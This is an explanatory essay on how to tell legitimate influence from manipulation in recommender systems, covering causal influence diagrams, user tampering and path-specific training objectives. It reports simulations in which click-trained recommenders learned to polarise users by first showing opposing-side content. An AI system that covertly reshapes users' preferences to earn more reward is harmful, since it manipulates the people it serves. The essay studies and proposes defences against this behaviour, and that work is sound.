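# Criteria for telling legitimate influence from manipulation in recommender systems

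## Why every recommendation influences its user

A recommender system is software that selects items to show a person, such as videos, songs or posts, from a collection too large to look through. These selections affect the people who see them. A listener who hears a lot of jazz may come to like it, and a reader who gets a lot of partisan news may become partisan. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several criteria for telling acceptable influence from manipulation. They need a criterion because a rule against changing users at all would forbid recommending altogether.

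### Policies, engagement and horizons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) describe recommenders as machine-learning systems that filter a catalogue using the past choices of a user or of people with similar tastes. This filtering is valuable because people have limited time and attention, and they can more easily choose something that suits their goals once the irrelevant options are gone.

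A recommender's policy is the rule it uses to pick the next item from what it has observed so far. Most policies are trained by an algorithm that adjusts them to earn more reward. The reward is usually engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks or watch time. For example, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, the ranking code that the social network X published in January 2026 predicts the probability of fifteen reactions to each candidate post and combines them into one weighted score. The reactions include a like, a reply, a share and a click on the author's profile, but also a block, a mute and a report. All fifteen are actions on the platform, so the score doesn't include what users think, a month later, of how the feed has changed their tastes.

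The horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards the recommender counts when it chooses. A recommender with a horizon of one step (researchers call it myopic) picks whatever is most likely to earn a click now. With a longer horizon it adds in the rewards of later steps, often multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a click two steps away counts γ² as much as a click now. Pinterest engineers give a current example. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, write the ideal objective for one user as

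J = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

where Rₜ is 1 if the user returns or stays active within a set time after the recommendation at step t, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over everything that may happen when the policy meets the user, including the ways in which the user changes.

Return visits are too sparse and arrive too late to train on directly, so Pinterest's engineers looked for early signs of them. They took people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and asked which behaviour preceded a jump to at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% of these people made the jump. Saving items and following chains of related images predicted it well, and Pinterest now uses rewards of this kind in its home feed, related items, search and notifications. Businesses ordinarily want customers to return, and the screening found correlations, which need not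 be causes. But the engineers did select training signals for their link to a lasting change in people's habits. Wang and colleagues describe a broader trend across the field from short-term signals to long-term engagement.

### How items change the person who sees them

The user state consists of the user's preferences, beliefs and moods at a given time, and it determines how the user responds to an item. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models the relation between policy and user as a loop. The policy shows a list of items, and the user picks one based on current preferences. The user state then changes, depending on the old state and the list. The policy produces the next list from earlier lists and choices, without ever observing the user state. Because the list is always an input to the next user state,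 a designer who chooses a policy also chooses how users will change, even if the designer never considered it.

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) draws on three findings from psychology to explain how recommendations change preferences. The best known is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In one experiment the paper cites, people saw pictures of invented products in various proportions, and each additional showing raised their rating of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain shrank to 0.03 points. In a simple formula for this effect, the user's preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards each item shown. If the fraction is one tenth, ten showings of the same item move them about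 65% of the way (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

The other two findings are operant conditioning and hedonic adaptation. In operant conditioning, people are drawn to content that is better than they expected and put off by content that is worse. In hedonic adaptation, enjoyment drifts back to a person's usual level; listeners in one study rated a song 15 points lower on a 100-point scale after a minute than after ten seconds. So a user who dislikes sport and is shown a lot of it may come to like it, dislike it more, or end up where they started. Most of these experiments were short and did not use a recommender, and Curmei and colleagues caution that their formulas need testing against real systems before anyone relies on them. Some more direct evidence comes from 2013 work by Adomavicius and colleagues, cited in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), in which recommendations pulled people's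 own ratings towards the ratings the system had predicted for them.

Even a simple policy, such as a fixed front page or a random selection of items, influences people because it exposes them to something. Influence therefore has to be defined by comparison, as any difference that a policy makes to the user state relative to a stated baseline policy, such as that fixed front page or random selection. A person whom nothing has shaped would not make a sensible baseline because, as Bonicalzi and colleagues point out, research on human decision-making gives little support to the idea of a self isolated from outside influence.

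### Influence, incentive and manipulation

A recommender has an incentive to influence its users when changing them would raise its reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a system scored on predicting clicks, which can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. The second option exists because some users produce more engagement than others. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is because the catalogue may hold more material for some tastes than for others, and because a strong taste for one kind of content may produce more clicks than a mild taste for many. The usual engagement metrics neither reward nor penalize the change in taste itself, so a system could completely overwrite a person's preferences and still score well, provided the person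 kept clicking.

A myopic recommender, which optimizes only for the user's immediate response, has no incentive to change what the user will like later, but the items it shows still change the user. Conversely, a system may have an incentive to influence its user and not act on it, because the strategy that would earn more reward is too hard to learn or because training stopped too early.

Changing the behaviour that a system predicts is not bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a program that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, the drivers brake and avoid the predicted crash. The program has changed the behaviour it was predicting, and the drivers are better off.

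Unlike "influence," the word "manipulation" is usually an accusation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* separates the question of what manipulation is from the question of when, and why, it is wrong. Philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from coercion and from rational persuasion, but they disagree about how much of the influence that is neither counts as manipulation. Recommenders mostly exert this kind of influence. A feed gets people to read an article by putting it at the top, without forcing them to read it and usually without giving them reasons to. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a study of robots that adapt to their owners, distinguishes manipulation from legitimate influence by whose interests the influence serves, and concludes that detecting influence is not enough to establish manipulation. One can accept that conclusion and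 still dispute where the study draws the line.

### What a usable criterion must do

A criterion that condemns harmless cases is of little use to a designer. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) reject a general bar on changing users' preferences for this reason, since people consent to the change in many situations. Someone who signs up for a course in classical music, for example, hopes it will change their tastes.

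The criterion must also cover the harmful cases, including those that simpler rules allow. For example, a ban on false stories would not stop a feed from making its readers partisan by showing them a one-sided selection of true stories.

The designer must also be able to compute it. Designers mostly have a log of items shown and actions taken, which leaves out a great deal. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because he recognised his friends in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

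*Recommended Selves* (2026) finds the same gap between what people click on and their second-order desires (their desires about which desires to have). A person may watch a video only because it was eye-catching, and a system that uses only behavioural data cannot tell this person from someone who likes that kind of video.

What a person wants to become seems highly relevant to whether a change in that person is acceptable, but it is among the things click logs record worst.

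### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger, 2023) reviews existing notions of manipulation and finds that they depend on four factors.

- **Incentives:** whether a change in the user would raise the system's reward. A causal influence diagram, which is a graph of how a decision affects other variables and through them the reward, can help to answer this.
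- **Intent:** whether the system acts as if the change in the user were part of the point of its choice, as opposed to a by-product. Applied to software, this is a claim about patterns of behaviour, and it does not require a conscious mind.
- **Covertness:** whether the user is unaware of the ways in which the system is working to change them.
- **Harm:** whether the influence leaves the user worse off.

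"Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" defines a system as manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. The definition does not require harm, so it includes manipulation that benefits the person.

The factors are combined because each is a poor test of manipulation on its own. An incentive to manipulate isn't enough, since a system may never act on it, although a long horizon gives it more opportunity to. Intent to change the user is too broad a test, because it would count a tutoring program that sets exercises to improve a pupil's maths, and any program whose users have agreed to the change it works towards.

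Under this definition, the tutor is not manipulative because the tutor's influence is not covert. But the covertness requirement may be too strict. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* reports that several authors object to it because clear cases of manipulation often happen in the open. A guilt trip, for example, can work on someone who knows what is going on. A looser view, which the paper calls the "laundry list" approach, defines manipulation as influence with some or all of the features on a list. This view is harder for a designer to apply, because they still have to decide what to do about a system with two of the features and not the other two.

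### The news example and the music example

Arguments about these factors are easier to follow with definite numbers. Suppose a news app shows each user one item a day for ten days, and that every item is either balanced or partisan. The user starts out with broad taste. A partisan item makes the user's taste partisan from the next day on, for good. The expected number of clicks per item depends on the user's taste that day:

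| User's taste | Balanced item | Partisan item |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Partisan | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Recommending only balanced items yields 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 expected clicks. Recommending only partisan items yields 0.3 on the first day, while the user still has broad taste, and 0.9 on each of the next nine days, for a total of 0.3 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.4. Compared with a balanced item, the first partisan item loses 0.2 expected clicks that day but adds 0.4 on every later day.

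Whether the recommender makes the investment depends on its horizon. Over one day, the balanced item scores higher, by 0.5 to 0.3. Over two days, partisan items score higher, by 1.2 to 1.0. Discounting later days prevents this only if the discount is heavy. Over all ten days, the partisan policy still beats the balanced one when the discount factor γ is above roughly one third.

With the same numbers, influence can occur without an incentive. By default, a myopic recommender shows balanced items for all ten days. But if it shows one partisan item on the first day as an experiment, the user turns partisan. From then on, the recommender shows partisan items, because they now have 0.9 expected clicks a day and balanced items have only 0.2. It ends with the same partisan user and the same 8.4 expected clicks as the recommender that planned ahead.

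Real people do not change permanently after one article. The closest published work to the example is a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, in which the change is gradual. Their recommender makes 30 recommendations to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for instance, starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on left-wing items and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two kinds. Kasirzadeh and Evans built in one rule for how users change, loosely modelled on studies of social media. Under this rule, seeing content from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on content from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75.

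They then trained a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to maximise clicks. With left-wing users, the learned policy used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify the user's politics. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing items, which got few clicks but hardened the user's views. In the second half it showed left-wing items, which the user was now more likely to click. It followed the same pattern with right-wing users, with the sides reversed. Centrists, whom the algorithm could not polarise, were shown the centrist content they had liked from the start.

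Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into their simulated users, so their result is not evidence of how far real readers can be moved. It does show that ordinary training on clicks can find a polarising strategy where one exists. Training found the strategy even without a gap as wide as the one between 5.0 and 8.4. A crude comparison policy, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best, collected similar rewards, but the algorithm still settled on polarising its users each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

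The same numbers can describe a music app that plays one song a day for ten days, with pop in place of balanced items and jazz in place of partisan ones. At first, the user gives 0.5 expected clicks to a pop song and 0.3 to a jazz song. Hearing one jazz song permanently turns the user into a jazz listener from the next day, and a jazz listener gives 0.9 to jazz and 0.2 to pop. Over the ten days, playing only jazz gets 8.4 expected clicks and playing only pop gets 5.0, so a recommender with a long horizon plays jazz from the first day.

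The two users differ only in what they want at the start. The music user wants to learn to like jazz, while the news user does not want to become partisan. Most people would say that the music app has done its user a service and that the news app has done something to its user that needs defending. The click figures do not reflect this difference, so any criterion based only on them must give the same verdict on both apps. The pair is therefore a test for every proposed criterion. To pass, a criterion must distinguish the two users by something other than their clicks, whether it uses the system's incentives, its intent, the user's reason, the course the user's preferences would otherwise have taken, or the user's endorsement of the change.

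## Manipulation as influence the system is rewarded for

On one view, influence becomes suspect when the system gains by it. Similarly, people trust a restaurant recommendation less once they learn that the restaurant pays the person who gave it. The news app's influence looks suspect by this standard, because the app gets 8.4 expected clicks from a reader who turns partisan and only 5.0 from one who stays broad.

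Every recommender is rewarded when it shows people things they click on, so the test on this view is whether it earns the reward by changing the user. Researchers use causal influence diagrams to distinguish rewards earned this way from other rewards.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Decision nodes represent the system's choices, utility nodes represent the reward it tries to maximise, and chance nodes represent the other relevant variables. A dotted arrow into a decision node marks information the system has when it chooses.

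*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an app that recommends a daily calorie intake (the decision) to improve its user's fitness (the utility). The right intake depends on how active the user is, which is a chance node. The app can't measure activity directly, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker, which is another chance node. A dotted arrow from the step count to the decision shows this reliance.

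Kasirzadeh and Evans draw the diagram for a recommender that acts over several steps. Each step has a record of past items and clicks, a new item, the user's preferences, and a reward. The recommender sees the record but not the preferences. The item and the preferences together determine whether the user clicks, the click goes into the record, and the reward depends on the record. Another arrow runs from the item to the user's preferences at the next step. In the news example, the first day's item can therefore affect the total reward along two routes:

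- day-1 item → day-1 click → reward
- day-1 item → day-2 taste → day-2 click → reward

Designers want the recommender to earn clicks by showing people items they already like. Kasirzadeh and Evans worry that it could instead earn clicks by changing people's tastes.

### The instrumental control incentive

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its decision can change its reward by way of X. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define this by comparing two averages:

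E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

U is the total reward when the system follows an optimal policy, and o is the information available when it decides. X_d is the value X would have taken if the system had made some other decision, d. U(X_d) is the reward if the system keeps its actual decision but X takes the value X_d. There is an incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, the average of U given o differs from the average of U(X_d) given o for some d.

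Under an older definition, a system had an incentive to influence X whenever it would benefit from being able to set X at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even when no move could bring this about. The newer definition covers only what the system's decision can affect.

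The structure of an influence diagram is enough to show where an instrumental control incentive could arise, without numbers for its probabilities or rewards. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive on a variable X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If there is no such path, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the reward. If there is one, we can always choose numbers that make each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that the decision controls the reward through X.

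Carey and colleagues illustrate the test with a lecturer who wants good exam results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects results, so the lecturer can have an incentive to influence attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer can't cause it and so can have no incentive to influence it.

The theorem covers one decision, but a recommender makes many. The usual solution is to treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision.

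### The incentive in the news example

In the news app, a path runs from the choice of items through the reader's taste to the clicks, so under the test the system could have an incentive to influence taste. The numbers from the first section show that it does, and how large the incentive is.

The optimal policy shows partisan items for all ten days and gets 8.4 expected clicks. Now suppose the app shows the same partisan items, but the reader's taste develops as it would have with balanced ones, and so stays broad. The app then gets 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 expected clicks. The change in taste accounts for the entire difference of 5.4 clicks. Without that change, switching from balanced to partisan items would reduce expected clicks from 5.0 to 3.0.

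The definition also covers an incentive to keep people as they are. If the app discounts later days so heavily that balanced items are its best choice, it still does better with a broad reader, who clicks on 50% of those items, than with a partisan one, who clicks on only 20%. The app therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the reader's taste, even though it has no reason to change that taste.

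### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans base their account of "user tampering" on these ideas. User tampering is *learnable* when the recommender can raise its expected reward by influencing the user's preferences. The app that heavily discounts future reward doesn't meet this condition, because changing its reader would only lower its expected reward.

A recommender *exploits* user tampering when its learned policy differs, in at least one situation, from the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Without that effect, the news app would always show balanced items, because a broad reader prefers them. It actually shows partisan items, so it exploits user tampering.

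Taken literally, this second definition is too broad. The myopic app from the earlier example shows one partisan item as an experiment, then keeps showing partisan items because the reader now prefers them. In a world without influence, it would have gone back to balanced items. Its policy therefore differs between the two worlds, even though it had no incentive to change the reader and only adapted to the change afterwards.

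The simulation of left-wing and right-wing readers described earlier tested whether ordinary training finds such strategies. Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and error how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation. They chose a simple form that provably converges on the best policy. With the deep-learning version common in industry, a harmless result might only have meant that training had missed a higher-reward, polarising strategy.

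The algorithm observed how many items it had shown the user from each of three sources and how many of these the user had clicked. It earned one point per click. Neither its inputs nor its reward included opinions, but it still learned to polarise users, including some who were not in its training. One of these was an "extremely left" user who began with a 0.5 chance of clicking on left-wing items and a 0.05 chance for the others. So a recommender can get more clicks by changing people's politics, even without an explicit model of them.

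### The strict position

A strict version of the view treats all incentivised influence on users as tampering, whether or not it harms them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* attributes a position like this to both Kasirzadeh and Evans and Krueger and colleagues. It fits Kasirzadeh and Evans better, because their definitions don't distinguish good changes in preference from bad ones. Krueger and colleagues accept that some changes a system causes are desirable, as their collision warning example shows.

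The best argument for the strict position is that it needs no ranking of preferences. Designers only have to ask whether reward depends on a change in users' preferences. A designer who wanted to penalise only bad changes would have to decide how much worse partisan preferences are than broad ones, and whether a move to the left is better or worse than a move to the right. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, doubt that anyone should write such a ranking into software. There may be no defensible ranking, and if there is, we may not trust the designers to describe it.

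The strict position also covers strategies that nobody has thought of. Krueger and colleagues note that, in general, managing incentives lets a designer discourage all strategies that rely on changing people's preferences without listing each one. The simulation illustrates this. A designer listing forbidden tactics might ban feeding left-wing readers more and more left-wing content, but would be less likely to ban showing them right-wing articles.

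### The mathematics tutor and the jazz listener

Many useful systems work by changing people, which is a problem for the strict position. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of a mathematics tutor. If the tutor's reward is the pupil's test score, its exercises affect the reward by changing what the pupil knows. It therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the pupil's beliefs about mathematics. Under the strict position, the tutor is tampering with the pupil when it acts on that incentive, but it would be useless if it didn't act on it.

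A defender can reply that the criterion should apply only to certain parts of a person. Kasirzadeh and Evans already sort variables this way, since they want the recommender to influence the record of clicks and object only when it does so by changing preferences. A designer could likewise allow influence on mathematical knowledge and forbid it on political opinion. I think this is the natural repair, but it gives up some of the position's main advantage, because a designer who is spared from saying which opinions are best must still say which parts of a person a system may influence.

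The repair doesn't help with the music example. The music and news apps both influence taste, and the two examples use the same numbers, so the test flags both apps. Forbidding influence on taste would stop the music app from teaching a willing listener to like jazz, but allowing it would let the news app make its readers partisan.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, reach a similar result with a user called Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially rates the system's attempt to influence him at −100, but once influenced, he rates each further attempt at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will influence him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. This seems objectionable, but Carroll and colleagues show that the same mathematics can describe a case where the influence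 seems desirable. They conclude that the formal structure alone may sometimes not be enough to identify the right objective.

### Incentives without influence, and influence without incentives

Even as a test for bad influence only, the incentive is unreliable, because a system may have an incentive and never act on it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise the system's performance, *revealed* if the learning algorithm would tend to find that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system behaves that way.

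Krueger and colleagues use a small game to show how much the learning algorithm matters. In each round, a program either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. A myopic program, which maximizes only its score in the current round, should always defect, and programs that learned by ordinary training almost always did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many programs now learned to cooperate, although each was still meant to be myopic.

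Something similar could happen to the news app if a company runs many myopic versions of it and keeps whichever has the most clicks after ten days. A version that happens to open with a partisan item gets 8.4 expected clicks, against 5.0 for the others, so it is more likely to be kept. Each version optimises only for today's click, but the company's selection favours those that change their readers. A diagram of a single version would not show this selection effect. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* raises the same possibility for real platforms, which repeatedly retrain and tune their recommenders.

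Harmful influence can also occur with no incentive behind it. Carroll and colleagues describe a myopic recommender that shows clickbait because it gets the most engagement now, which erodes the user's trust in later recommendations. The recommender has no instrumental control incentive on trust, because trust affects only later rewards, which it doesn't count. They therefore use a broader definition, under which a recommender has an incentive for influence whenever every optimal policy changes the user compared with a policy of doing nothing. This covers the clickbait case, but it requires defining what "doing nothing" means for a recommender.

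Finally, Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive to influence one variable means little if another variable acts as its proxy. A news app with no incentive to influence its readers' opinions might still have one to influence which commentators they follow, and the effect on their opinions could be much the same.

### Why remove the incentive anyway

Defenders can concede most of this and still want to remove the incentive. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* predicts that a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour systems learn in practice will come from training incentives. If so, removing those incentives would prevent a good deal of it, whichever definition of manipulation is right.

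Farquhar and colleagues think the case for removing a recommender's systematic incentive to change its users is strongest where nobody can specify the right preferences. They would rather it had no such incentive than an incentive to give users the "right" tastes, and they propose a training objective for this, which the next section explains. Such a recommender would have no incentive to keep people's tastes fixed either. Krueger and colleagues stress this difference because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence, and a system with an incentive to preserve their preferences might interfere.

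The drawback is that the music app plays pop for ten days, and the listener who hoped to learn to like jazz doesn't learn to. I think that is acceptable for a news feed but a bad tradeoff for a tutor, whose whole purpose is to change the pupil.

Removing the incentive also leaves side effects in place. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is safe only if the user's preferences are stable, meaning that influence not aimed at them is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and hear from many sides. But the reader in the news example has unstable preferences, since a single partisan item shown by accident is enough to change them permanently.

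## Training a recommender not to use its influence on preferences

Farquhar and colleagues remove the incentive by changing the score that a recommender learns from. A recommender trained this way still changes its users through what it shows them, but it gets no credit for the clicks it gains by changing them. In the news app, the score would leave out the 5.4 extra clicks that come from turning a broad reader partisan.

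### Delicate and stable states

The method starts by dividing the system's surroundings into a delicate state and a robust state. The delicate state is both *subtle*, meaning that a reward for it is hard to specify, and *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate action can easily do harm there. The robust state is everything else, and the system may use it to earn reward. In a recommender, users' preferences would be delicate, while the bandwidth that videos use would be robust because the company knows what bandwidth costs.

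Preferences are subtle because any ranking of them is open to dispute, but other things can be subtle for different reasons. For example, a trading program could have a precise reward for raising a share price, but the law might still forbid raising the price this way as market manipulation.

The method also depends on the *stability* condition, that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but stays shut when people fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. Similarly, a website that makes programmers type out a command before it deletes their work protects them against accidents, but not against an intruder, who can type the same command. The method suits systems like these, which are vulnerable to deliberate interference but mostly unharmed by accidents.

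### The path-specific objective

The new score is called a path-specific objective because it counts only the reward that reaches the system along permitted causal paths. It builds on work by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose "path-specific effects" medical researchers have used to measure how a treatment works through some routes and not others. To score a candidate action, the designer takes four steps:

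1. Choose a default action to compare it with.
2. Work out how the delicate state would evolve if the system took the default action.
3. Put those values in place of the ones that the candidate action would really produce.
4. Add up the reward that the candidate action would earn under this substitution.

In symbols, the system picks the action a with the highest average value of

U(π, Z_ā, a)

U is the total reward, and π is the policy that the system expects to follow afterwards. The default action is ā, and Z_ā stands for the values that the delicate state would take after it. Ordinary training uses Z_a instead, so the delicate state responds to the action under consideration. (The full definition also subtracts the reward of the default action, but this is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect which one wins.)

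In the influence diagram, the substitution deletes the arrows from the system's actions to later preferences. It also deletes the arrows from the robust state to later preferences, because an action could otherwise affect preferences indirectly. For example, a good recommendation might make a reader more loyal, and a loyal reader sees more of the app's content, which could change their preferences. Without these arrows, no path leads from the decision through preferences to the reward, so by the graphical test there is no instrumental control incentive on preferences.

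Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways of filling in the delicate state:

| Method | Value used in the score | Example for the news app |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What a trusted default policy would lead to | The taste of someone who reads a fixed front page |
| State baseline | What a rule for natural change predicts | One broad reader in 200 turns partisan each day |
| Fixed state | The value at the start | The reader's taste today |

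They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a simulation good enough to show how people would have changed under a different policy. A state baseline needs only a rule for how preferences tend to develop. A fixed state is the easiest to use, and works if the designer can record the state and expects it to change little. With any of these methods, the substituted value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action under consideration, or the incentive returns. How to choose a fair baseline is a separate dispute that also affects other criteria.

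### The news app under the new objective

Suppose the designer of the news app holds taste at its current value. For a reader with broad taste, ten balanced items score 5.0 and ten partisan items score 3.0, so the app shows balanced items. The calculation leaves out the 8.4 clicks that the partisan plan would actually get.

A reader might instead become partisan for other reasons, perhaps after long arguments with friends. Partisan items then score 10 × 0.9 = 9.0 and balanced ones 10 × 0.2 = 2.0, so the app shows partisan items. It follows the reader's taste but isn't rewarded for producing it. The objective isn't meant to improve people's tastes, which will disappoint anyone who thinks a news app should broaden partisan readers' views.

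A myopic app would make the same choices here, because today's item affects tomorrow only through taste. The two designs differ when today's item has other lasting effects. Suppose a good item increases loyalty, making the reader more likely to open the app tomorrow. A myopic objective leaves out this benefit, but a path-specific objective includes it if the designer has classed loyalty as robust. The designer can therefore have the app plan for long-term loyalty without giving it an incentive to change taste.

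### The barging experiment

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the objective on a small task in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent gets a reward of 1 for taking a long path and 10 for taking a short one, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns no reward itself but clears the path. The person's position is the delicate state.

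An ordinary agent barges the person into the river, takes the short path and gets a reward of 10. To show what this reward leaves out, Farquhar and colleagues also computed a corrected score that subtracts 11 for barging, which gives the ordinary agent −1. The path-specific agent is not given the penalty either, but it evaluates each plan as if the person would stay on the path. This makes the short path worthless, so it takes the long one and gets 1 on both scores.

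They then made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, so that it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident. It then took the short path, which was now clear. Its average reward was 1.43, and its average corrected score was 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this flexibility is often what people want, and that an agent that always refused the short path would do worse even on the corrected score. The result is less reassuring for recommenders, because a news app that accidentally made a reader partisan would collect the extra clicks and have no incentive under its objective to undo the change.

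### The recommendation simulation

The second experiment used a simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built for their study of hidden incentives. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty, which determines how often such users turn up, and a set of ten interests, one for each type of article. After the recommender puts an article at the top of the page, two things change:

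- The user type's loyalty rises by 0.03 times its interest in that kind of article.
- Its interest in that kind of article rises by 0.003. The simulation then rescales all ten interests, so that a gain in one is a loss for the others.

The first rule represents people's habit of returning to services that suit them. The second represents the illusory truth effect, the finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before.

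Krueger and colleagues trained 20 copies of a small neural network to predict which article a user would pick. In some runs they added population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst copies with copies of the best. This made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The user base typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training increased the change in users when accuracy was above 60% and reduced it when accuracy was lower.

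Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each copy to a different simulated population at every step. If a copy changes its users, the next copy gets the benefit. In the game of cooperating and defecting, swapping reduced unwanted cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, but it failed in the news simulation. The 20 populations start out identical but become different over time, and Krueger and colleagues suggest that the best recommendations for one may then be wrong for the next. Farquhar and colleagues add that each copy eventually returns to a population it has influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

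Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds. They treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They applied the path-specific objective when selecting which copies survive in population-based training. They scored each copy on the clicks it would have received if users' interests had developed differently, rather than on its actual clicks. In the fixed-state version, users kept their original interests. The policy baseline used the interests that random recommendations would have produced, and the state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step.

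All three versions slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Loyalty changed about as quickly as before, as intended. Context swapping looked effective at first because it slowed learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate and caused more drift.

Interests still drifted under every method. Even random recommendations changed them, because these simulated users always grow more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows users the same topics more often, so it changes their interests faster, whatever its incentives. The path-specific objective removed the drift caused by selecting recommenders for their influence, but the drift caused by accurate recommendations remained.

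### Frozen preference models

Everitt and colleagues had already proposed a simpler design. It trains a separate model of the user's original preferences and rewards the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of for actual clicks. Farquhar and colleagues show that this is equivalent to their own objective with a fixed state.

The design works only if the model predicts what the *original* user would click on. If its training data come from people who have already read a string of recommended posts, its predictions will reflect how those posts changed their opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw that post alone.

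A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (2021), a critique of this design, gives an example. A site suggests five posts one at a time, and a user leaves if they don't click on a suggested post. Users click on a cat post half the time and on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but anyone who has read one panda post clicks on every later one. Five panda posts get 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 expected clicks and five cat posts get about 0.97, so a recommender that maximises real clicks shows panda posts. A model trained on single posts has no data on how reading one panda post affects later clicks, so it predicts about 0.66 clicks for the panda sequence, and the recommender shows cat posts.

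The same commenter doubts that a real platform could build such a model well. A platform can learn little about a person's original opinions from that person's clicks alone, so it has to pool data from many users, which makes it hard to separate users' opinions before the influence from their opinions after it. Using only one post per user would avoid this problem but would discard most of the data.

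Frozen preference models also go out of date. If a model records a reader's taste for balanced items at sign-up, the recommender will keep suggesting them long after the reader has become partisan for reasons unrelated to the recommender. The designer can update the model from time to time, as long as training doesn't reward the recommender's current choices for their effect on later updates.

### Estimating the score and choosing what to protect

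Beyond a single step, experiments cannot in general measure the path-specific score, however many users take part. Suppose today's item makes a reader more loyal. That loyalty leads to more visits tomorrow, which the score should count. It also exposes the reader to more of the app's content, which changes the reader's taste, and the score should exclude that effect. To measure the score directly, an experimenter would need the reader's loyalty to increase when determining visits but stay the same when determining taste, which is impossible. Farquhar and colleagues note that the score can be calculated in a simulation, or with additional assumptions about how the variables relate. Its accuracy for a real recommender therefore depends on how accurate the simulation or assumptions are.

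The designer also has to draw the causal diagram and at least partly observe the delicate state, which is difficult when that state is someone's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues describe deciding what counts as delicate as a complicated ethical decision. For example, they let the recommender influence loyalty freely, so it keeps its incentive to attract users who are easy to predict and drive away those who are not. In the original simulation, this kind of change left the service with one type of user. That could be seen as fair competition for an audience or as a harm to everyone who used to find the service useful, and the mathematics can't be used to decide between these views.

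### Side effects

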